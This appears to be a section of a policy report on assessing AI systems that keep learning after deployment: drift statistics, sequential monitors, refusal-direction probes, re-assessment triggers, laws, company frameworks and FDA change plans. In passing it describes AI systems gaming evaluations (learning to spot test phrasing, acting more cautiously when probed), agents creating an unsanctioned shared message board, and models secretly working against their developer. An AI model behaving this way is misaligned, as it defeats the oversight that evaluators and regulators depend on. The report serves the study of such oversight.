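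Averages can also mislead. Thomson Reuters built Thomson-1.0-Large by continuing to train an open model, Qwen3.5-397B. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports an average safety score of 83.6, up from 71.4 for the original model. The whole increase came from political neutrality, which rose from 51.5 to 97.3. Robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3, and the score for adversarial testing fell from 95.9 to 93.4.

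### Evaluating a trajectory

Comparing two snapshots of a system can show that it has changed, but reveals little about how it will change next. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, proposes that evaluators study the whole path of change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system after turn *t* of session *s* by its state, *z*_s,t, which includes its memories, weights and past conversations. The next state depends on the current one, the latest input, the system's output and any feedback. A full state is far too detailed to evaluate, so they summarise it in a "behavioural profile", *b*_s,t, of capabilities and dispositions, much as psychologists describe people by their traits. The profile changes as the system learns, and it changes differently in copies that interact with different users.

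The profile does not include the specific facts a system has stored, its tools or its permissions, so an assessor would have to check these separately. An agent that memorises a password or gains access to a bank account, for example, could become more dangerous without any change in its profile.

The proposal aims to map the profiles a system could reach and estimate how likely each is, including how much effort an attacker would need to push the system into a bad one. It also aims to forecast where a particular fork is heading, early enough for someone to intervene.

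To make the map, evaluators would build a "trajectory elicitation sandbox", an environment in which many copies of a system learn over many sessions. For a customer-service agent, it might work like this:

1. Evaluators start 300 copies from the same baseline.
2. Some copies receive scripted requests, some deal with simulated customers who react to their answers or try to manipulate them, and some choose their own next task.
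3. Each copy receives feedback and learns from it just as the deployed system would.
4. After every ten rounds, evaluators switch off learning, test the copy's capabilities and dispositions, and then let it continue.

The refund simulation by Shao and colleagues did something similar with a single agent. Running hundreds of copies could show whether the sudden change in the agent's behaviour was typical or a fluke.

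The sandbox results would then be used to train a predictive monitor. Each training example would pair a system's state and its upcoming interactions with the profile that evaluators measured later. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a simple precedent, a statistical model by Bigelow and co-authors that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context.

Forecasts could fail if small differences between systems grow, a problem that weather forecasts also have. If two forks of a system differ by 0.001 on some measure and the gap grows by 10% with each update, it reaches 1 after 73 updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 24 updates.

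Testing 300 copies could also miss some of the ways a system can behave. A system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, which mathematicians call attractors, and its early experience may determine which one it settles into. Even if all 300 copies became polite and careful, a rare sequence of inputs could lead another copy into a worse pattern. Testing can therefore prove that a bad pattern exists, but it can't rule one out, however many copies behave well.

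Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to avoid both problems, for example with update rules that make small differences shrink. This is plausible, but they report no experiments. The forum post *angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends their approach but leaves open whether anyone can overcome these problems. The sandbox seems worth building even if forecasting never works, because it could reveal common failures before users encounter them.

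Some of the tools for this testing already exist. *SCLATE* (2026) describes software that carries an agent's state across restarts and records whether each model call came from the memory system or the rest of the scaffold. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) runs systems through long sequences of problems in changing environments. Its scoring rewards improvement with experience, so evaluators would have to add tests of dispositions.

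### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts at the baseline (*p*₁ = 0.01) and 2% later (*p*₂ = 0.02). If evaluators give each snapshot *n* independent prompts, the measured difference has a standard error, or typical size of random error, of:

SE = √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

At the 5% significance level, evaluators report a change when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, they would detect it only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time (80% "power"), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

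*p*₂ − *p*₁ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.0099 + 0.0196] / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 prompts per snapshot

At that size, evaluators would expect about 23 harmful answers from the baseline and 46 from the later snapshot. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general formula, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for such calculations.

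Many safety tests are much smaller. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 240 harmful prompts, which was enough to detect changes of tens of percentage points. By the same approximation, a test of that size would detect a rise in the rate from 1% to 2% only about 15% of the time. The rate would have to reach about 5.5% for an 80% chance of detection.

Evaluators can reduce the number of prompts in two ways. The first is to use more prompts for the baseline, which they measure only once. With 10,000 baseline prompts, each later snapshot needs about 1,700. The second is to give both snapshots the same prompts and look only at those where the results differ, a method known as McNemar's test. In the best case, where every prompt that produced a harmful answer before still does so, about 780 prompts are enough. In practice evaluators will need more, because a model can answer the same prompt differently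 each time.

These figures assume the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten different requests. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that assumed independence. If overlap had the same effect here, the test would need more than 20,000 prompts instead of 2,300.

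### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of raising no alarm when nothing has changed. For 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

If evaluators compare all 30 daily results with a single baseline of the same size, the tests aren't independent, because they share the baseline's random error. The chance of at least one false alarm is then nearer 50%, but a baseline that happens to be too high or too low can cause false alarms day after day. This is another reason to measure the baseline with more prompts.

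The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 30 daily tests, each uses a level of 0.17%, and the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 3.14 standard errors. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even when the tests aren't independent. Keeping the same 80% power requires roughly twice as many prompts, or 4,700 per snapshot. Tracking ten dispositions for 30 days requires a correction for all 300 tests.

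The Bonferroni correction requires evaluators to know in advance how many tests they will run, but a deployed system may run for years. Farran (2026) explains in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test repeated without end will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. Evaluators could instead treat monitoring as a series of bets.

Suppose an evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the harmful-answer rate has risen from 1% to 2%. Each harmful answer multiplies the stake by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and each harmless one by 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99. If the rate is still 1%, the bet is fair, since the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. The stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can check after every answer and raise the alarm at 20 while keeping the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. If the true rate is 2% from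 the start, the alarm comes after roughly 850 prompts on average.

This calculation assumes the baseline rate is known exactly. The stake also shrinks while the system is stable, typically to about 0.0001 after 3,000 prompts, so a later change takes longer to detect. The evaluator can restart with a new stake, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) therefore recommends dividing the permitted error among the restarts. With 12 monthly restarts, the alarm threshold would rise from 20 to 240.

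In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that a common industry method, which repeats a test without such corrections whenever new data arrive, raised false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's version of the betting method also checks whether the AI model grading the answers has changed. The current grader regularly rescores a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Since those answers never change, any shift in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced the grader with a newer model, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs.

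The guarantees still depend on assumptions about the data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a related type of detector raised alarms in all 135 runs on real forecasting data that broke its assumptions. Before relying on any detector, an assessor should run it on a frozen copy of the system for as long as the planned monitoring period and count the alarms.

### Choosing forks without reading everyone's data

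A provider with 100,000 forks can't run full tests on all of them. If 1% have become dangerous, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous fork (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If 0.1% have, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance.

Giving 300 forks the full test of 2,300 prompts each would take 690,000 prompts, but evaluators can use fewer by testing in stages. They could first give each fork 50 prompts, then give the full test to any fork flagged for three or more harmful answers. A fork that answers harmfully 10% of the time has an 89% chance of being flagged, compared with 1.4% for a healthy fork, which is still at 1%. About four healthy forks would be flagged, along with most of the badly changed ones. If only healthy forks were flagged, the two stages would take about 24,000 prompts in total. The full test should use new prompts, because the forks were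 flagged partly by bad luck on the old ones.

This screen would miss 92% of forks whose rate had only doubled to 2%. If most forks had changed that much, though, evaluators could probably detect it by pooling the results from all 15,000 screening prompts. They would have to treat each fork as a cluster when they calculate the error, because all of a fork's answers reflect the same memory.

A simple average over forks can also hide a serious change in one group. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same testing budget. A provider could therefore sample more heavily from forks that learn fast or give medical advice. It should still choose some forks at random, in case the danger is in other forks.

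Private data make this harder, because a fork's answers may repeat what its user told it. One solution is to run the prompts and an automatic grader inside the customer's environment and send out only a count, such as three harmful answers out of 50, but then nobody outside can check the grader for mistakes. Evaluators could also create forks with simulated users, or ask customers to volunteer theirs. Simulated users may be unrealistic, and volunteers may use the system more cautiously than other people, so it would help to check whether the two methods give similar results.

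### When the system learns from its tests

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan warns that a system might overfit to repeated tests, especially if it learns from the feedback. For example, an agent might save a note that people who ask about pathogens in formal language are satisfied with a refusal. It would pass the next test but could still help someone who asked casually.

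Testing a copy that can't learn prevents most of the ways a test can change the system. The evaluator copies the system being tested, blocks changes to the copy's memory and weights, gives it simulated versions of its tools, and starts a new session for every prompt. Afterwards, the evaluator deletes the copy and keeps the transcripts out of future training data. The copy must still be able to read its existing memory, or the evaluator will be testing a different system.

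A copy may still recognise a test because of what the fork had already learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that a system could learn to associate formal questions and systematic probing with evaluation, and behave more cautiously when it encounters them. Prompts that resemble the fork's real traffic make this less likely. Evaluators can also score what an agent does instead of how careful it sounds. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) gives the example of causing a real failure during a task and checking whether the system notices and repairs it.

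Evaluators can also use held-out tests, which they keep secret until they use them. If a fork refuses 99% of familiar harmful prompts but only 90% of new ones of the same kind, it may have learned the old test. The new prompts might also be harder, so evaluators should give them to the saved baseline too. To do that, they need to keep the baseline runnable and not just save its scores.

Chan also discusses metamorphic testing, which checks whether a system's answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release. An evaluator could similarly check whether a fork refuses the same request from a new user and a long-standing one. Evaluators then don't need to decide on a correct answer for every prompt, but the test misses a fork that has become equally unsafe with everyone.

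The compute and labor required depend heavily on the kind of test. For the 100-billion-parameter example model, answering 2,300 prompts with 1,000 tokens each takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute one firm's fork uses for a day of learning. It takes much more work to have experts search for new ways around a refusal, or to run agent tasks that last for hours. Evaluators can run the prompts often and save the more demanding tests for snapshots that look suspicious, plus a few chosen at random.

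Even small tests become impractical if systems change fast enough. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 snapshots a day, and testing each with 2,300 prompts would take about 1.7 billion prompts.

### Monitoring the mechanisms behind refusal

The Oxford group suggests that if researchers could identify the parts of a model that produce refusals, they could check after each update whether those parts still work. No one can test every possible prompt, but checking 50 internal features might be quick. The check might also give early warning, because a mechanism could weaken before the model starts to fail behavioural tests. The group acknowledges that mature methods for tracking such mechanisms as a model learns don't yet exist.

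Researchers can already track one simple measure. They run harmful and harmless prompts through a model, average its internal activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is the "refusal direction", **r**. After further training, they calculate it again and measure the angle between the old and new directions:

similarity = (**r**₀ · **r**₁) / (|**r**₀| |**r**₁|)

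A value of 1 means the direction hasn't changed, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction drifted during ordinary fine-tuning in all three models it studied, most of all in the early stages. The paper's suggestion that this drift contributes to the loss of safety is only a guess.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give a strong reason for caution about monitoring the angle of the refusal direction. They compared direct training on safe answers with a gentler method that trains the model to match its original outputs. On Mistral, the gentler method preserved the refusal direction better, but direct training led to far fewer harmful answers. A monitor based on the angle would have raised more concern about the model that gave fewer harmful answers. On Llama-3-8B, most refusals after direct training survived even when the researchers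 removed the refusal direction, so the monitor would have tracked a direction that the model no longer needed for most refusals.

The angle also ignores the signal's strength, so the similarity would still be 1 if harmful prompts activated the same direction much more weakly. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes between harmful prompts moving away from the region of activations linked to refusal and that region changing shape. An assessor would need more than one measure to detect both changes.

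Monitoring a whole circuit, a small network of connected parts, may not be reliable either, because the circuit can change during training. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found circuits containing less than 1% of a model's parameters that could produce refusals on their own. Removing one from a version of Llama-3-8B that had received no safety training raised its rate of harmful answers from 48% to 91%. When the researchers followed the circuit through 20 checkpoints of safety training, the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%, even though the training was meant to strengthen refusals.

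Independent searches of the same checkpoint found circuits with an average overlap of only 26%. An assessor who searched afresh every month might therefore see a large difference even if the model hadn't changed. Starting each search from the previous circuit gives a higher overlap, but the result depends partly on the starting point. Nobody knows how much overlap to expect from a model that is learning normally.

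These experiments used fairly small open models and deliberate training, so they don't rule out better methods for systems that learn from users. For now, Xie seems right to put monitoring observable behaviour first and treat internal measurements as an optional extra. An outside assessor may also not have access to a model's internals.

Internal monitoring may work better for systems that learn only through memory. Their weights stay fixed, so the mechanisms researchers found at the baseline are still there. An assessor could give a fork the same harmful request with and without its memories and compare how strongly each version activates the refusal direction. Chan notes that probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, perform about as well as language-model classifiers and cost far less to run. Researchers haven't yet applied them to continual learning, however.

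## When a new assessment should be required

A provider can't repeat a full safety assessment after every update, so somebody has to decide in advance what will trigger a new one. This re-assessment trigger can depend on elapsed time, added compute, a capability gain, a measured change in behaviour, or a change in how the system learns.

### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a provider could avoid it |
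|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, such as six months | Any change that the assessment tests for | Harm done between the dates | Restore an older snapshot just before the date |
| Added compute, such as a fourfold rise | Large training runs | Changes through memory, scaffold or tools, and small weight updates | Use methods that the count leaves out |
| A capability gain | New dangerous skills, wherever they come from | Greater willingness to misuse existing skills | Test with a poor scaffold or little time to reason |
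| A measured change in behaviour | Drift in the dispositions that evaluators track | Dispositions that nobody tracks | Use too few prompts, or let the system learn the test |
| A change in how the system learns, such as turning on shared memory | A new route for drift, before it has had any effect | Slow drift through an existing route | Launch with every feature on, or call the change minor |

Requiring a new assessment after a fixed period is the simplest rule because it works no matter how the system changes. But the provider knows the date in advance and can prepare for it. For example, it could restore January's memories just before an April assessment and pass with a system that its customers weren't using. An assessor can prevent this by having the provider save regular snapshots and choosing which one to test.

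How often a compute trigger fires depends on how much data one set of weights learns from. The example model from earlier sections took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so another 2.7 × 10²⁵ would quadruple its total. A large provider that trains on 10¹² tokens a day would add that much compute in 45 days, a popular specialist product in about 12 years, and one firm's fork in about 12,000 years. Even for the large provider, assessments would soon become rare, because at a steady rate of learning each quadrupling takes four times as long as the last. The second assessment would come 180 days after the first, and the third about two years after that.

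A capability trigger can catch gains that compute counts miss. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these "non-model gains", meaning gains that don't come from a better base model. In one example, a model with four billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers found a better way to use extra computation at answering time. A system's maximum capability is therefore hard to determine, since somebody can always build a better scaffold or give it longer to reason. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do within a given time. A rule could fix those resources in advance, so that a provider can't report "no gain" after a half-hearted test.

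Behaviour triggers measure dispositions directly, but they can give providers a reason to run weak tests. Small tests often miss real changes, so a provider that had to re-assess after any "statistically significant" change could usually avoid re-assessment by asking fewer questions. The rule would have to specify the smallest change the test must be able to detect and require comparison with the original baseline.

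A provider normally knows when it changes how a system learns, because its staff must turn the feature on. The unsanctioned message board that METR found in OpenAI's evaluation is an exception. If agents create a shared memory for themselves, nobody at the provider has made a decision that could trigger an assessment.

### One slow drift under each trigger

Suppose a customer-service agent gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts at its first assessment, and this share rises by 0.25 percentage points a month as the agent collects memories. The table shows the chance that a single test of 2,300 prompts detects the rise when compared with a baseline test of the same size. The last column assumes that users send 100,000 requests a month similar to the test prompts.

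| Months since the assessment | Harmful answers | Chance that a test detects the rise | Extra harmful answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 12% | 125 |
| 3 | 1.75% | 59% | 1,125 |
| 4 | 2% | 80% | 2,000 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 97% | 4,500 |
| 12 | 4% | Almost 100% | 18,000 |

An annual audit would find the agent's rate of harmful answers at 4%, by which time it would have given 18,000 extra ones. Detecting the drift at six months would cut that number by three-quarters, because when the rate rises steadily, most of the extra answers come in the second half of the year.

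These chances are for a single test. A provider that planned four tests a year and corrected for false alarms would have a 38% chance of detecting the rise at month 3 and a 92% chance at month 6. Monthly tests would add less than one might expect, because after one month the rate has risen so little that evaluators would need about 28,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, even without correcting for false alarms.

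Monthly tests detect sudden changes, such as the one in the refund simulation, much sooner. If the agent jumped from 1% to 4% on a random day, the change would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average with monthly tests, six weeks with quarterly ones and six months with an annual audit.

A trigger based on a fourfold increase in training compute would never require a new assessment in this example, because writing memories adds nothing to training compute. A trigger based on new capabilities wouldn't require one either, because the agent hasn't learned to do anything new.

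An assessment triggered by a change in learning can come too early to detect drift. If the drift began when the provider turned on shared memory, an assessment would be due that day, before any harm, but the evaluators would measure a rate of 1% and pass the agent. To catch the drift, they would have to simulate months of learning beforehand, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, or test the agent again later.

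A sensible rule would therefore combine triggers. An assessment would be due as soon as a new form of learning was turned on, and again after three and six months. The provider would also run the 2,300 prompts every month, and a significant rise would bring the next full assessment forward. The rule would still set a maximum interval between full assessments, in case the monthly prompts tested the wrong thing.

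### What the law requires

The closest existing rule to this combination is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help providers show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, must run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, user access or affordances, which include a model's tools and permissions.

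A signatory must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident, and advances in testing that cast doubt on the earlier results. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

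Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. One exemption applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. A model that has gained no skills but refuses requests less often doesn't qualify, because its propensities have changed. A provider can't honestly claim this exemption without testing for changes in behaviour.

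This suits continual learning fairly well. The Code compares the model with the explanation in its report, so many small updates can add up to require a new assessment. Signatories must also monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback, bug bounties and public forums. Goemans and colleagues see this monitoring as one way to deal with models that drift into unsafe behaviour, though they think much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

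The Code's main limitations are its incomplete coverage and its reliance on the provider's judgement. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways. The chapter doesn't cover models below the compute threshold unless the Commission designates them.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

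The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, so developers in effect set their own threshold. Even a strict framework might not cover the agent in the example, because the agent only kept collecting notes and its provider never deployed a modified version.

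SB 53 contains one calendar rule. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. This covers systems that are learning inside the company before release, but it doesn't set how often developers must carry out the assessments.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it leaves developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. That flexibility also lets developers comply with a minimal document. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He worries that a company could file one document for the law and use a different one "for real".

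Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so the timing doesn't depend on what a developer considers substantial. But in the example above, a year is long enough for the rate of harmful answers to quadruple. The audit also has to measure that rate, because auditors who only checked that a developer had followed its own written procedures could pass the agent even after the rate reached 4%.

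### What companies require of themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first tied re-assessment to "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods. A model trained twice as efficiently counts as having used twice the compute.

Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it could not measure their effect precisely. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

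Anthropic's six-month condition could have required a new assessment in the example, if collecting memories counted as an improvement. But that assessment was about whether a model had reached dangerous levels of capability, so evaluators could have complied with the policy without measuring how often the agent refused harmful requests.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this rule with Risk Reports, to be published every three to six months. Each report covers several models, so a model already in use can be reassessed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers, partly because of experience with earlier Anthropic models.

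Redwood Research is sceptical of a similar argument about misalignment that spreads during deployment. Even if no earlier model has shown the problem, this is only modest evidence that a more capable one won't show it. Redwood wants Anthropic's overall risk assessment to discuss whether a model's motivations change during deployment, because the Mythos report implicitly assumed that they did not. A report every few months on a system that keeps learning is useful only if it drops that assumption.

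OpenAI's April 2025 framework mainly requires a new assessment after specific events, such as the release of a new frontier model, an unexpectedly large capability gain from a minor update, or a significant change in deployment conditions that means the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Turning on shared memory could count as such a change in conditions. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, so a change in disposition alone might not require one.

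These rules suit systems that learn in use better than a threshold based on a multiple of compute does, but each company decides what counts as "significant" or "material". A trigger is also useful only if the assessment that follows is good, as the release of GPT-4o's sycophantic update showed.

### Inspections by the calendar

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel proposed monthly or quarterly risk inspections in place of a single check before deployment. He argues that if a company updates its base model every day using millions of work sessions, the moment between training and deployment will no longer mean much.

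Dwarkesh also predicts that continual learning will push companies to release models earlier. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. A company whose model learned mainly from users would lose four months of experience by waiting that long, so competition would shorten the period before release, when evaluators now do most of their work. This strengthens the case for inspections after release.

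He doesn't want governments to write a safety regime into law yet, because nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year. This is a fair objection to putting detailed tests in a statute, but it is weaker against a general duty to allow inspections if a regulator can change how often they happen and which tests they use.

The right interval may also change as development speeds up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-month interval covers as much progress as a year did before. The estimate is about new models, though, and doesn't measure how fast a deployed system would drift.

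Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for mandatory assessments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases its outline for legislation on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he wants an assessment whenever a company starts developing a new model or tries to deploy one internally. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) gives a similar account.

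That would mean repeated assessments for a company, but not necessarily of the same model. Neither account mentions a schedule for re-assessing a model already in use. If a law treated each of Cursor's five-hour updates as a new model, Cursor would need several assessments a day, but if it treated them all as the same model, learning in use would never trigger another assessment.

Common Dreams also describes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This would give evaluators time for slower tests. But if the model kept learning during a 90-day wait, they would not have tested the version that began work on the successor. In the worked example, harmful answers would have risen from 1% to 1.75% after 90 days. A law could avoid this problem by requiring the company to freeze the model during the waiting period, or to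 test it again at the end.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators embedded in an AI company could notice changes between scheduled assessments. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

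Keeping customer data private is reasonable, but most of what a fork has learned comes from its customer. Unless Anthropic runs tests for METR inside customers' environments, METR can study the model that all customers share much more easily than it can study how individual forks have changed.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in SecureBio's access tier need approval to publish.

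On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The blogger quoted above sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including checkpoints | Only that run in the first phase |
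| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects cover training and internal use more than systems that customers have used for months. Apollo will check whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, which is the closest any of these projects comes to testing for drift after deployment. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. Four months would give an 80% chance of detecting the drift in the worked example, but only if evaluators tested the same system at the start and end.

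thezvi considers the four evaluators good choices but argues that their access falls well short of an employee's. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That gap matters for re-assessment, because OpenAI's framework leaves the company to decide when a change is significant enough to need another look.

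Evaluators also need enough independence to announce an unwelcome result. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

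Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays directly for the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

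A law could reduce both problems by letting embedded evaluators require a new assessment. They would be well placed to notice when a provider turned on a new kind of memory and called it a minor feature. But a provider that could end their contract at any time would still have considerable influence over how often they used that power.

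## How to approve a range of changes in advance

A provider that updates a system every few hours can't wait for approval each time. A regulator can instead approve a predetermined change plan, which describes the changes the provider may make without asking again. The best-developed version applies to medical devices in the United States.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs another application. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed an exception. The FDA can authorise a plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make any change that follows the plan. The non-binding advice in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a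 plan into three parts, which a 2025 edition with the same title keeps:

- a description of each planned modification
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the modifications
- an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the modifications and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The FDA wants a limited number of specific modifications, each tied to a test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its software on new data, support another make of camera, or improve results for one group of patients, but the device has to keep its intended use. The protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance and requires separate data for training and testing.

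In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software on more data to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's.

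The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies, the new version detects 89%, and the margin is 3 percentage points. If the manufacturer has tested each version on 2,000 emergencies, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2.9 to +0.9 points, and the update passes because the lower end is within the margin. With only 200 emergencies per version, the same detection rates give an interval from −7 to +5 points, so the update fails.

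In the previous section, a provider could avoid re-assessment by running a test too small to find a significant change. Here the manufacturer has to show that performance has not fallen too far, which is harder with a small test, so it has an incentive to run a larger one.

The baseline matters too, because if each version only had to stay within 3 points of the last one, ten updates that each lost 2 points could all pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 70%. The FDA's example avoids this by comparing every version with the original device. US law has a similar rule for companies that seek clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the company must compare its device with the version from before those changes.

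In another scenario, retraining leaves both the monitor's error rates unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The plan has no test for predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can market the software for that use. This requirement would be a weaker safeguard for a general-purpose assistant, because users can discover and use a new ability that the provider never advertised.

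The manufacturer also has to follow the protocol as written. In the FDA's ventilator example, a manufacturer makes a planned improvement but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It therefore needs a new application, even though the FDA had authorised that type of change.

A plan can cover devices that learn automatically, without a person reviewing each update. It can also allow different updates at different hospitals if it explains which local conditions justify them, so in principle it could cover forks. The FDA says that it "will consider" automatic updates, suggests that manufacturers set firm boundaries on them, and recommends discussing them with the agency first. But in all six of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer makes each change itself and tests it before release.

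Aviation regulators have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only models that developers freeze before approval, so it gave no way to approve a system that learns in flight.

### The AI Act's rule for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, a separate category from models with systemic risk. High-risk systems include safety components of some regulated products, as well as systems for listed purposes such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. A provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

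A later change is a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes from continued learning if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed those changes during the conformity assessment.

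Article 15(4) adds a duty to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns from later. For example, a recruitment tool might learn only from the performance of people hired on its advice. It would then have no data on how the candidates it rejected would have performed.

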